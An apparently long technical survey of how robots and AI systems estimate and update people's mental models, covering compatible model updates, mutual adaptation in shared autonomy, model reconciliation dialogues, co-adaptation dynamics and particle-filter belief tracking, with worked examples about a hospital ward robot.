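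After 75 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Some players got a compatible update, which left only a subset of the old errors, such as those on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which introduced new errors. Players with the compatible update scored higher than players whose Marvin never changed, and those with the incompatible update scored lower because they had to learn Marvin's errors again.

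Before the update, a player who knows all of Marvin's weaknesses accepts 80 of every 100 labels, all correct, and earns 3.2 cents per object. If all the errors after the update are new and she keeps playing the same way, she accepts 65 correct labels and 15 wrong ones, and her earnings fall to 0.2 cents per object. She would earn more, 1 cent per object, if she had learned nothing and accepted every label.

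After a compatible update, the same player still earns 3.2 cents. She gains nothing from the improvement until she discovers that some of the objects she has been avoiding are now safe. Compatibility is defined only in terms of new errors, so it doesn't include this missed gain. The ward robot's update is fully compatible by that definition, since every report that used to be right still is, yet the informed nurse will keep sending porters to closed doors. A designer who wants to know how an update affects people has to count needless caution as well as misplaced trust.

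### Training for compatibility

Ordinary training does not produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, for three prediction tasks and two types of classifier, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a negative one:

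| Prediction | Type of classifier | Old performance | New performance | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
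| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The score of 0.40 means that the new classifier got 60% of the old one's correct cases wrong. It can therefore be right more often than the old one only if the old one was right less than 62.5% of the time. So although the new classifier ranked patients better, it may not have made more correct recommendations, and part of the incompatibility may be a loss of accuracy.

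Their remedy is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c\, \mathbb{1}[h_1(x) = y]\; L$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss for an example $x$ with true label $y$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the old version got that example right and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda_c = 1$, a new mistake counts twice as much as one the old version also made. As $\lambda_c$ increased, the classifiers at first became more compatible with little loss of performance, but further gains in compatibility reduced performance more. Two other penalties, which trained the new classifier to copy the old one's probabilities, did worse because the new classifier also copied the old one's poorly calibrated confidence.

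This penalty treats all users alike. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts it to each user's own cases. In one set of tests, the average change in the trade-off ranged from −6.4% to +10.2% across eight personalised versions, with large differences between users. The "users" were categories of people in a dataset, such as husbands and wives, so the tests show what the training can do but not whether a person's model of the system was still accurate after the update.

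Marvin's errors followed a pattern based on two or three visible features, which players could learn in a few dozen rounds. Nobody can sum up the weaknesses of a language-model assistant so briefly. The game is therefore not a reliable guide to how long people take to adjust to a new version of such an assistant.

### A robot whose rules changed every two weeks

Outside the laboratory, people may not notice that an agent's rules have changed. Rueben, Klow and colleagues (2021), in *Mental Models of a Mobile Shoe Rack*, built a robot that stored people's shoes during a yoga class and changed its rules of behaviour every two weeks. Over six weeks, they held 28 interviews with six participants about what the robot could sense, how it decided what to do and whether it communicated with other people.

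Participants' models of the robot became more predictive at different rates. Some experimented with the robot to find out how it worked. They also drew on their knowledge of other things, and thought the robot could sense things it had no visible sensors for. A recurring question was whether the robot acted by itself or somebody controlled it remotely.

That last question matters for an agent that gets updates. Someone who believes in a hidden operator, like the office worker who thought her manager set the display by remote control, can attribute any new behaviour to that operator.

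Rueben and colleagues present the study as a source of hypotheses about how people react to changing rules. With six participants, it can't show how common each reaction is. For the ward robot, the most useful hypothesis is that nurses will need different lengths of time to catch up after an update. If so, a transition model with the same learning rate for everyone would be too fast for some nurses and too slow for others.

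### When the person may follow the robot's lead

An agent can also adapt to the person while she is still learning about it, which researchers call co-adaptation. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) studies this with a robot arm that a person steers by joystick. Two bottles stand on a table, and the person wants the left one first. The robot prefers the right one, perhaps because the left one is too heavy.

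Whether the robot should insist depends on how the person will react. The *bounded-memory adaptation model* describes her reaction in two steps. First, she works out which strategy the robot is following, but only from its last $k$ actions, because people don't remember a whole interaction. If $m_r$ is a possible strategy, $x$ the arm's position and $a$ the robot's action, her belief is

$$P(m_r \mid \text{last } k \text{ steps}) \propto \prod_{i=t-k+1}^{t} m_r(x_i, a_i)$$

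where $m_r(x_i, a_i)$ is the probability that a robot with that strategy would take action $a_i$ from position $x_i$. If the arm moves straight ahead, it could be heading for either bottle, and she learns nothing. Second, if she is following strategy $m_h$ and believes that the robot is following a different one, she switches to the robot's strategy with probability $\alpha$:

$$P(m_h' \mid \alpha, m_h, m_r) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } m_h' = m_r \\ 1 - \alpha & \text{if } m_h' = m_h \end{cases}$$

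The number $\alpha$ is her *adaptability*. The robot can't observe $\alpha$ or her strategy, so it keeps a joint estimate of both and updates it from her joystick movements.

Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for $\alpha$ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and that both strategies are obvious from the movements. The robot heads for the right bottle, and she keeps pushing left. A person with adaptability $\alpha$ does this with probability $1 - \alpha$, so Bayes' rule changes the five probabilities to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The chance that she will switch next time falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and after a second refusal it falls to 0.17. If she had switched at the first opportunity, it would have risen to 0.75.

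The robot also needs a reason to give in, because only it moves the bottles in this task and it would otherwise always take the one it prefers. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore gave it 11 points for the better bottle, 10 for the other, and a penalty of 0.32 for each step on which the person would think it was disagreeing with her. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, three steps of disagreement subtract 0.96 points, slightly less than the extra point for the better bottle, and four subtract more than that point. So the robot will insist if it expects her to give way soon and comply if it expects her to hold out.

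They tested this with 51 people, who each cleared the table three times. Each person first chose a bottle, and the researchers then made the other bottle the robot's preferred goal. For one group, the robot always went for its own choice. For another, it always helped with the person's choice. For the third, it followed the model and adapted to how the person responded.

With the adaptive robot, 12 of 16 people switched to the robot's choice at least once, and nine did so on the final attempt. With the robot that always helped, only two of 17 changed their goal. So most of the switching was a response to the robot, and all but one of those who switched said so when asked.

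Teams with the adaptive robot scored higher than teams whose robot always helped (p = 0.001). People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that ignored them (p = 0.010) and rated working with it more highly (p = 0.017). The adaptive robot's trust rating, 3.94 out of 5, was not significantly different from that of the robot that always helped. With only 16 or 17 people in a group, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

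Two features of the design weaken the comparison. The researchers told both groups with a responsive robot that it had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they didn't tell the group whose robot never gave way, so some of that group's distrust may have come from surprise. The better scores also reflect a rule the researchers made up, since neither bottle was really better. The study shows that people will often follow a robot's lead without losing trust in it, but it doesn't show that following it made them better off.

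*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) also applies the same approach to carrying a table and to passing people in a corridor or similar space. In these settings, mutual adaptation led to better performance than a robot that only adapted to the person, and people's trust in the robot was similar. Carrying a table needs no artificial penalty, because the table doesn't move if the two partners push it in opposite directions.

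The main gap for an agent that tracks a person's model over weeks is that the person's adaptability stays fixed. The robot updates its estimate of $\alpha$, but the model doesn't allow the person to become more willing to follow the robot as she comes to trust it, or less willing after a bad suggestion. A memory of one step was enough for the bottle task, but it would not describe a nurse who remembers what the robot did last month.

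### Dialogue that corrects both models

When the person and the robot disagree about something, the person may be right. Ordinary model reconciliation assumes that the agent's own model is correct and edits only the person's. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose to drop this assumption. In their framework, each side has a policy, which is what it will actually do, and a prediction of the other's policy. The aim is to find explanations in both directions that minimise

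$$d(\pi^{H(R)}, \pi^R) + d(\pi^{R(H)}, \pi^H)$$

Here $\pi^R$ is the robot's policy and $\pi^{H(R)}$ is the person's prediction of it. Likewise, $\pi^H$ is the person's policy and $\pi^{R(H)}$ is the robot's prediction of it. The function $d$ measures how far apart two policies are, and the dialogue ends when the distance between each policy and its prediction is small.

The person can start the dialogue by interrupting, or the robot can start it when she does something it didn't predict, by describing what it expected and asking her to explain the difference. A language model then identifies which side lacks a fact and suggests one to add. If the robot's model was incomplete, the robot updates it and tells her so. If her model was incomplete, the robot tells her the missing fact. She then restates what the robot has told her, which would show that she has taken it in, as a message to a nurse's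 phone doesn't.

Moorman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a person and a robot organise a dinner party, but they report no results. They plan to count how many facts would have to change to make the two models match. In the planned tests, both sides start with facts that are true but incomplete, and the correct model is the two sets of facts combined. The tests don't cover the situation after an update, when the person holds a belief that is no longer true. Her belief would contradict the robot's facts, and adding more facts wouldn't resolve the contradiction.

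Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system that does handle contradictions, for a robot arm on a wheelchair. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model compares the question with the robot's list of known objects, the objects it currently detects and the conditions for each action, and stops at the first mismatch. The robot may not know the object, may not have detected it or may lack the skill, or some condition may be unmet. The comparison may also show that the robot can do what the user asked.

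If the robot refuses to open a drawer because it has recorded the drawer as already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the system overwrites the record. If an object is missing from the robot's records, a vision model searches the camera view for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view.

Besch and colleagues prepared 40 short exchanges and ran each one three times through a digital copy of the robot. The system correctly explained undetected objects every time and unmet conditions 78.8% of the time, and it gave correct advice on recovery 78.1% of the time. A model given the picture but none of the robot's internal records did worse on all three. Some errors came from names in the robot's database. It listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes mistook the cabinet for a bag. When the researchers supplied translations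 of such names, accuracy on unmet conditions rose to 92.4%.

One of the researchers and a language model graded the answers, and their grades agreed closely. But the same model had produced the answers, so it might have missed its own errors. The researchers also operated the real robot themselves, in two short demonstrations. They have not yet tested whether users understand the robot better after these explanations.

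This system infers one difference from each question, so it does not need a full estimate of the person's model. This is a sensible way to begin, but it reveals a mistaken belief only if the person asks about it. The informed nurse who keeps sending porters after the update has no obvious reason to ask anything. Overwriting the robot's record is also risky, because if the user is wrong about the drawer, the correction copies her mistake into the record.

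### Two learners who miss each other

If both sides correct themselves at the same time, they can still disagree. Nurses might learn that "closed door" means "no path" just as the manufacturer, having heard that nurses take the words literally, changes the robot to use them that way. Each side has then adopted the other's old meaning.

A simple calculation shows when this happens. Suppose that the robot, on finding a doorway occupied, waits for a time $a_t$ before asking people to move, and that a nurse expects it to wait for a time $h_t$. At first, she expects one minute and the robot doesn't wait at all. After each session, she moves her expectation a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what the robot did. The robot moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards $\hat h_t$, its estimate of what she expects:

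$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \alpha(a_t - h_t), \qquad a_{t+1} = a_t + \beta(\hat h_t - a_t)$$

In the model of Nikolaidis and colleagues, $\alpha$ is the chance that a person switches strategy completely. Here it is the size of a gradual move. The average of many people who each switch completely with chance $\alpha$ would also look like this gradual move.

Write $g_t = h_t - a_t$ for the gap. If the robot's estimate is current, so that $\hat h_t = h_t$, subtracting one equation from the other gives

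$$g_{t+1} = (1 - \alpha - \beta)\, g_t$$

The gap closes fastest when $\alpha + \beta = 1$. When the sum is higher, the nurse and the robot overshoot and the gap changes sign each time. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, they swap values forever. The nurse expects no wait when the robot waits a minute, then expects a minute when it doesn't wait.

Suppose instead that the estimate is one session old, so that $\hat h_t = h_{t-1}$. The robot then misses the nurse's latest move, which was $\alpha g_{t-1}$, and the gap becomes

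$$g_{t+1} = (1 - \alpha - \beta)\, g_t - \alpha\beta\, g_{t-1}$$

In the first session there is no older expectation to confuse with the current one, so the old estimate does no harm until the second:

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = \beta = 1$, current estimate | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| $\alpha = \beta = 0.6$, current estimate | 1 | −0.2 | 0.04 | −0.008 | 0.002 |
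| $\alpha = \beta = 0.6$, estimate one session old | 1 | −0.2 | −0.32 | 0.136 | 0.088 |
| $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.2$, estimate one session old | 1 | 0.2 | −0.08 | −0.04 | 0.002 |
| $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0$ (the robot never changes) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.064 | 0.026 |

In the third row, after the first session, the nurse expects a wait of 0.4 minutes and the robot waits 0.6, so her expectation is close to what it does. But the robot is still adjusting toward the one minute she originally expected, so it raises its wait to 0.84 while her expectation rises only to 0.52. If the robot had never changed, the gap between her expectation and its wait would have been at most half as large in each session from the second to the fourth.

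A robot that changes slowly does better than either. With $\beta = 0.2$, the robot and the nurse converge faster than they would if the robot didn't change, even when it uses an old estimate, but the nurse does more of the adjusting. With current estimates, they meet halfway if $\alpha = \beta$, while with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$ she moves three quarters of the distance.

The robot's best speed also depends on her speed. If she moved only a tenth of the way each time, a robot with a current estimate would do best with $\beta = 0.9$. The differences between people in the shoe-rack study suggest that no single value of $\beta$ would suit everyone on a ward.

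### Where people and adaptive machines settle

The nurse and the robot in this example both want only to agree. When their goals conflict, the machine's way of adapting also affects who gives way. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three experiments with 20 people each. Participants moved a mouse or a finger to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their own action $h$ and on a machine's hidden action $m$. The machine had a cost of its own:

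$$c_M = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 - hm + h^2$$

This is lowest when both actions are zero, which was not the best outcome for the person. For any given $h$, the machine's best choice is $m = h$.

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted its action step by step to lower its cost. When it adjusted slowly, play settled near a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing alone. When it adjusted quickly, it matched the person's every move, and people learned to take advantage of this. Play moved to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side leads and the other responds. The person led and was better off. The drivers who exploited a robot car that predictably gave way had a similar advantage.

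In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to its rule for choosing $m$, then chose the best rule given that response. People adapted, and the two moved towards an equilibrium in which each side correctly predicts the other's response. This equilibrium also favoured the person. The shift was statistically significant in how people responded to the machine, but not in the actions themselves.

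The third machine tried pairs of rules that differed in how strongly it reacted to the person, and kept moving towards whichever lowered its own cost. It ended up close to its own optimum, which left the person worse off, even though people still responded to the bar in front of them about as well as they could. The machine didn't need to estimate what people wanted or believed, so an agent can steer people just by testing its own behaviour on them.

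The participants couldn't see the machine's actions and controlled a single number, so these results may not carry over to people who can watch an agent, question it or refuse to use it. Each experiment had 20 people, so a result may be fairly far from a predicted equilibrium even if the difference isn't statistically significant.

### Slow down, announce or keep adapting

Announcing a change works best when the change can be stated in one sentence, as the ward robot's new door rule can. Suppose each wasted trip gives a nurse who knows the old rule a 0.3 chance of noticing the new one. She will make 3.3 wasted trips on average before she learns it, so 30 such nurses will make about 100. If an announcement has a 0.8 chance of teaching her the rule immediately, the expected total falls to 20. The robot can also use its estimate of each nurse's model to decide who needs the message, since a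 nurse who always took "closed door" literally has nothing to unlearn.

Bansal and colleagues point out that announcements often aren't practical. Developers may update a system too often for people to retrain each time, and a classifier's errors can shift in ways that nobody can summarise. For such systems, limiting new errors during training makes more sense.

Changing an agent slowly protects against outdated estimates, as the table of gaps shows, but a robot altered in tiny steps could become very different before anyone notices. In the rating experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people were less likely to revise their view of an AI system when an outcome was close to what they expected. One clear, announced change is easier to learn than twenty small ones. Delaying the fix for a dangerous fault, however, could do more harm than a few days of confusion.

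An agent can reasonably adapt continuously when it gets frequent evidence of what the person expects, as a robot arm does from a joystick. The ward robot gets far less evidence, so it should keep its behaviour fixed until it has seen several responses. Otherwise it can't tell whether the person is reacting to its latest behaviour or the previous one. Chasnov and colleagues' machines similarly kept their rule fixed within each trial of the second and third experiments.

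## Keeping a running estimate with tests and resets

The ward robot has so far needed only one number, the probability that the nurse knows its rule about doors. Most agents must track more. A person can hold any combination of beliefs about a dozen rules, or think that a delivery robot minds mud slightly, strongly or not at all. An agent can store its estimate of such beliefs as a list of possible models, each with a probability, or as a particle filter, which is a large set of weighted guesses. If ordinary work provides too little evidence to correct the estimate, the agent can test the person.

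### Lists of possible models

Sreedharan and colleagues divide the features of the person's model into those the agent is sure of and those it considers merely possible. Each possible feature $f$ has a probability $p(f)$ of being in her model, and a candidate model $m$ has the probability

$$P(m) = \prod_{f \in m} p(f) \prod_{f \notin m} \bigl(1 - p(f)\bigr)$$

where both products run over the possible features only.

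In one example, a rescue robot is unsure what its commander believes on four points: whether each of two paths is clear, whether the robot can use its hands, and whether it needs them to clear rubble. That gives $2^4 = 16$ candidate models of her beliefs. The robot can still give an explanation that works for all 16 by telling her that it can't use its hands, that clearing a passage requires hands, and that one of the two paths is blocked. It doesn't need to mention the other path, because its plan is now the best one whatever she believes about that path.

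The *robustness* of an explanation is the total probability of the candidates in which it makes the agent's plan the best one. An explanation with a robustness of 1 is *conformant*. A program can find one without checking every candidate by building one model in which the task is as easy as the possible features allow and another in which it is as hard as they allow. If the agent's plan works in the hardest model and no other plan is better in the easiest model, then the agent's plan works in every candidate and no other plan is better in any of them.

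Suppose the robot on the ward estimates a 0.84 probability that the nurse knows the door rule. A bare "door closed" message about a blocked doorway then has a robustness of 0.84. A robot that required a robustness of 1 would attach the explanation to every such message until it was certain that she knew the rule. It would never need to test her, but it would waste a lot of her time. Sreedharan and colleagues also describe agents that ask questions first, which rules out some candidates and shortens the explanation.

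The formula treats the features as independent, but beliefs often aren't. After the explanation that led some nurses to distrust the robot's corridor reports, a nurse had a 0.84 probability of knowing the door rule and a 0.16 probability of distrusting those reports. Only nurses who knew the rule had begun to distrust the reports, but multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.16 × 0.16, or about 0.03, for a nurse who distrusts the reports without knowing the rule. To avoid this error, the robot has to store a probability for each whole model instead of each feature.

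### Weighted guesses about a reward

A list of features is poorly suited to matters of degree, such as how far a person thinks a robot will go to avoid mud. Lee and colleagues use a particle filter for this. Their delivery robot loses 3 points for crossing a patch of mud and 1 for each step, and gains 3.5 for recharging its battery. The person knows these three things matter but not how much. Each particle is one guess at the weights she has in mind. Doubling all three weights would not change the best route, so the method scales every set of weights to length 1, which places the particles on the surface of a sphere.

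Take the robot's two-step detour around mud, where someone who thought that mud was harmless would have expected the direct route. Let $n_{\text{robot}}$ and $n_{\text{alt}}$ list how often each route crosses mud, recharges and takes a step. The robot's route is at least as good as the alternative under weights $w$ if

$$w^\top (n_{\text{robot}} - n_{\text{alt}}) \ge 0$$

The difference between the lists is $(-1, 0, 2)$, because the robot's route crosses one fewer mud patch and takes two more steps. The condition is therefore $w_{\text{mud}} \le 2\,w_{\text{step}}$. Both weights are negative, so crossing a mud patch is penalized at least as much as taking two steps. The condition cuts the sphere in half, and Lee and colleagues call it a half-space constraint.

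In the next demonstration, the robot drives through mud instead of making a four-step detour, which sets an upper limit on the penalty for mud, equal to the penalty for four steps. A wrong answer in a test also produces a constraint. If the person draws a route that the robot would not take, the particles consistent with her answer are those for which her route scores better than the correct one.

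The researchers' earlier methods excluded every belief on the wrong side of a constraint. The particle filter only reduces its weight. Let $\mu$ be the direction of the constraint, scaled to length 1 and pointing into the consistent half. Apart from a constant that is the same for all particles, the update multiplies the weight of a particle at $x$ by

$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mu^\top x \ge 0 \\ e^{\kappa\, \mu^\top x} & \text{if } \mu^\top x < 0 \end{cases}$$

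On the inconsistent side $\mu^\top x$ is negative, so the factor shrinks smoothly with distance from the boundary. The number $\kappa$ sets how fast.

The following table traces four invented particles through the two demonstrations and a test, with $\kappa = 2$ and recharging left out. In the test, the person faces another four-step detour and wrongly predicts that the robot will take it.

| What she thinks mud costs | Start | After the robot's detour | After its drive through mud | After her wrong answer |
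|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 1 step | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 3 steps (correct) | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 6 steps | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

If the robot had deleted inconsistent particles, only the correct particle would have remained after the two demonstrations. Her wrong answer would then have deleted that one too, leaving the robot with no estimate. Because the robot reduced the particles' weights instead, it ends up undecided between three steps and six, which is a good reason to show her another example.

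The table also shows that the filter lowers the weight of overestimates of mud's cost more slowly than it does for underestimates. The robot's drive through mud barely reduced the weight of "6 steps" because distance on the sphere is an angle. A cost of six steps is only about 5 degrees beyond a cost of four, while a cost of zero is 63 degrees short of a cost of two. Even a particle for someone who thinks the robot would never cross mud keeps 62% of its weight.

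Lee's doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), describes the method in more detail. Lee set $\kappa$ to 2 for everyone because that value seemed to give the right balance of signal and noise. A $\kappa$ of 0 would mean that people learn nothing from a demonstration. The same value also governs how strongly the filter reacts to test answers, even though a demonstration changes what a person believes and an answer is evidence of what she already believes. Someone might learn slowly from demonstrations and still answer tests consistently.

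To choose the next demonstration, the robot picks 25 particles spread widely over the likely beliefs. It works out the route a person with each belief would expect, then looks for a demonstration that would surprise the person without being too hard to follow.

### Resampling and resetting

After many updates, a few particles may carry nearly all the weight. The program measures this with the effective number of particles,

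$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is now the weight of particle $i$ and the weights sum to one. If ten of 1,000 particles have a weight of 0.09 each and the rest share the remaining 0.1, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 12. The program is then spending most of its effort on guesses it considers hopeless and has too few where it needs detail.

When $n_{\text{eff}}$ falls below a threshold, the program *resamples*. It draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights and shifts each one slightly at random. It also adjusts the number of particles, since a widely spread estimate needs more than a narrow one. The program resamples only below the threshold because doing so too often would fill the filter with near-copies of a few guesses. Resampling is meant to improve the set of particles without changing the robot's estimate of the person.

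Resampling can't help when all the particles are wrong. Suppose they all lie close to the correct reward weights, and the person then predicts that the robot will go two steps out of its way to cross some mud, as if mud earned points. The update multiplies every particle's weight by about 0.24. The program then rescales the particles' weights to sum to one, which returns each to its old value and leaves the estimate unchanged. Because these weights are still equal, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is as high as it can be, so the program doesn't resample.

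The only sign of a problem is the total weight before rescaling, which has dropped from 1 to 0.24. If this total falls below a separate threshold (0.3, say), the program *resets* the filter. It draws new particles from the distribution that the latest answer implies and adds them to the old ones. That distribution is even over the consistent half of the sphere and thins out beyond the boundary. Lee borrowed the idea from work on the "kidnapped robot" problem, in which a robot has to work out its position again after someone moves it without any signal to its software.

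A robot resamples when its particles represent a sound estimate poorly, and resets when the estimate itself has failed. The ward robot that had set its estimate to 1 after one explanation could use a reset to change it, which Bayes' rule would never do. But the new particles depend on a single answer, which may have been a slip, and only the old particles contain what the robot had learned about the person's view of recharging.

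### Does the full loop teach better?

Lee and colleagues built the filter into a teaching program. It groups related constraints, such as the lower and upper limits on the penalty for mud, into a lesson. After the demonstrations, the person predicts the robot's route in new settings, which are designed to look different from the examples and contain distracting clutter. If she gets one wrong, she sees the right route beside her own, then a simpler demonstration of what she missed, then another test. If she fails again, tests and feedback continue until she succeeds. The program uses her answer to identify what she missed, which may be something the lesson never covered.

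The researchers recruited 206 people online and analysed 68 in each of three groups. One group saw only demonstrations selected in advance (the open loop). The second also took a test after each lesson and received feedback (the partial loop). The third received remedial teaching as well (the full loop). Everyone learned about the delivery robot and about a robot that can fetch a skateboard, which makes moving easier but may not be worth the trip. Coloured shapes stood in for mud and the other objects, so people couldn't rely on what they already knew about those objects.

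Afterwards, participants predicted the robot's route in six new settings for each task. The measure was *regret*, the reward the robot would lose by taking the predicted route instead of its best one. For comparison, one needless trip through mud costs 0.64. Participants also guessed the weights, and Lee's thesis reports how many people got the sign of every weight right:

| | Open loop | Partial loop | Full loop |
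|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret, both tasks | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Average regret, delivery | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Average regret, skateboard | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| All signs right, delivery | 34 of 66 | 37 of 68 | 40 of 68 |
| All signs right, skateboard | 36 of 66 | 34 of 66 | 37 of 68 |

The full loop had 43% less regret than the open loop (p = 0.027). The partial loop did not differ significantly from either. Most of the benefit came from the harder skateboard task (p = 0.014 for full against open). When the researchers scored each route simply as right or wrong, they found no significant differences, so the full loop seems to have made people's mistakes less severe without clearly making them rarer.

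The three groups did not differ significantly in how well they said they understood the robot (p = 0.41). In the skateboard task, participants rated the partial loop harder to use than the open loop, perhaps because the tests exposed their mistakes but no further teaching followed. According to Lee's summary, the full loop was more usable in one of the tasks, but the detailed results show no significant difference in its favour.

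These results don't show that tracking each person's beliefs helped. Compared with the open loop, the full loop added tests, feedback and remedial demonstrations, as well as the particle filter's live choice of what to show. All groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, so having more of them doesn't explain the full loop's better results. But no group received remedial teaching from a fixed list, without an estimate of each person's beliefs. If such a group had done as well as the full loop, the filter would have been unnecessary.

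Some details of the procedure also make the result less certain. The researchers ran the full-loop group first, to find out how many demonstrations and tests to give the others, so they didn't assign people to all three groups at random. They excluded two people, both from the full-loop group. One had passed every test during teaching, so excluding this person probably made the full loop look worse. The other had needed an exceptional number of attempts, so this exclusion probably made it look better.

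Participants' guesses at the weights are the closest check on the filter, and they are not encouraging. Even after the full loop, more than two in five people got at least one sign wrong. Either some of them thought the robot liked something it avoids, or the reverse, or they could predict routes without a clear idea of the weights. The filter models people as holding definite weights, but nobody compared its particles with individual participants' stated beliefs.

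### Knowing the weights without being able to use them

In a follow-up study in Lee's thesis, one group saw only a chart and a list of the weights, which stayed on the screen during the tests. A second group had the full loop, and a third had both. The full-loop group seems to be the same 68 people as in the first study. Average regret was 0.66 with the weights alone, 0.24 with the full loop and 0.22 with both. Yet people who saw only the weights rated their understanding at 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.65 in the full-loop group.

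In the filter, a particle at exactly the right weights represents a person who predicts every route perfectly. But people who could read those weights on the screen still made serious mistakes, because they had to plan a route, and the group with only the numbers had no practice at that. The filter can't represent a planning mistake, so it will count one as a wrong belief about the reward. The robot may then try to correct a belief that was already right.

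Asking people for their reasons can help tell these cases apart. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, also a thesis, did this with the same two tasks. A control group predicted the robot's route in each test, and a second group also explained its predictions. A third group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it and then drew the right one. Narayan took the wrong routes from common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data. Where no single route dominated, Narayan looked for different routes that reflected the same misconception, for example that mud carries a smaller penalty than two steps.

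The thesis classified 363 written explanations from 25 people. Fifteen of them mostly reasoned about costs and rewards, as the particle filter assumes, and they generally predicted the robot's routes better than the rest. Two mostly copied earlier demonstrations. Others restated the task or described how confused they were. Someone who copies can predict the right route without holding any belief about the weights, and their explanation may reveal this when the route alone does not.

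Narayan also retested people 24 to 36 hours later, which Lee and colleagues had not done. Thirty of the 39 participants came back. The groups did not differ significantly on either test. Between the two tests, the average number of right answers rose in the groups that wrote explanations and fell in the control group. Narayan takes this as a sign that explaining mistakes helps people remember, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.590 for right answers and p = 0.234 for regret). Only 8 to 12 people per group returned, and Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40.

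The study used a particle filter to plan its lessons in advance and gave everyone the same ones, so it provides no evidence on whether live tracking works. It does offer a way to collect evidence about a person's reasoning and a first, very small look at what people retain the next day.

### Tests that teach

Lee and colleagues use tests partly because of the *testing effect*, a finding from educational research that people learn more when they spend part of their study time being tested. But testing complicates the estimate. The person's answer shows what she believed before the test, and by the time the robot has processed it, the test and the feedback may have changed her beliefs.

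The robot should therefore make two updates, in the right order. Suppose it puts the probability that the nurse knows the door rule at 0.6 and asks her what "closed door" means. Nurses who know the rule answer correctly 90% of the time, and those who don't know it guess correctly 20% of the time. She gets it wrong, so Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.8} \approx 0.16$$

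The robot then tells her the right answer. With the usual 0.8 chance of uptake, the estimate rises to $0.16 + 0.84 \times 0.8$, or about 0.83. After correcting her, the robot is more confident that she knows the rule than it was before it asked. If it left the estimate at 0.16, it would explain the rule again to a nurse who had probably just learned it.

### Beliefs that no particle can represent

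The filter searches only among weights for a known list of features. Huang and colleagues make the same assumption about the passengers of their self-driving car, and Lee and colleagues told participants which features mattered. Outside a study, a person may think that the delivery robot avoids mud because it can't drive on it, or that it prefers routes near walls. No point on the sphere represents these beliefs. Resetting doesn't help, because the new particles come from the same sphere. The filter will still settle on the weights that come closest to fitting her answers.

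Repeated resets could at least serve as a warning. If the filter fails soon after each reset, the list of features is probably wrong, and the robot should ask the person an open question.

The method also depends on the worlds being small. The delivery task has 10 squares and the skateboard task has 24. Lee computed the best behaviour for 2,500 sets of weights in advance so that the program could respond quickly. With many more features, the particles would have to cover far more possibilities, and people find it hard to reason about more than a few factors at once.

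### Adding a forgetting step

Between one event and the next, the particles stay where they are, however much time passes. That does little harm in a single session, but a robot that met the same person again a month later would start from an estimate of what she believed on the day of the lesson. A simple remedy is to mix the estimate with the one the robot had before any teaching:

$$\bar b(x) = e^{-\lambda \Delta}\, b(x) + \left(1 - e^{-\lambda \Delta}\right) b_0(x)$$

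Here $b$ is the estimate at the end of the last session, $b_0$ is the estimate before the first session, $\Delta$ is the number of days since the last session, and $\lambda$ is the decay rate of an exponential forgetting curve. The program applies the formula by replacing each particle with a fresh one drawn from $b_0$ with probability $1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta}$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, it replaces about 30% of the particles after a week and 78% after a month.

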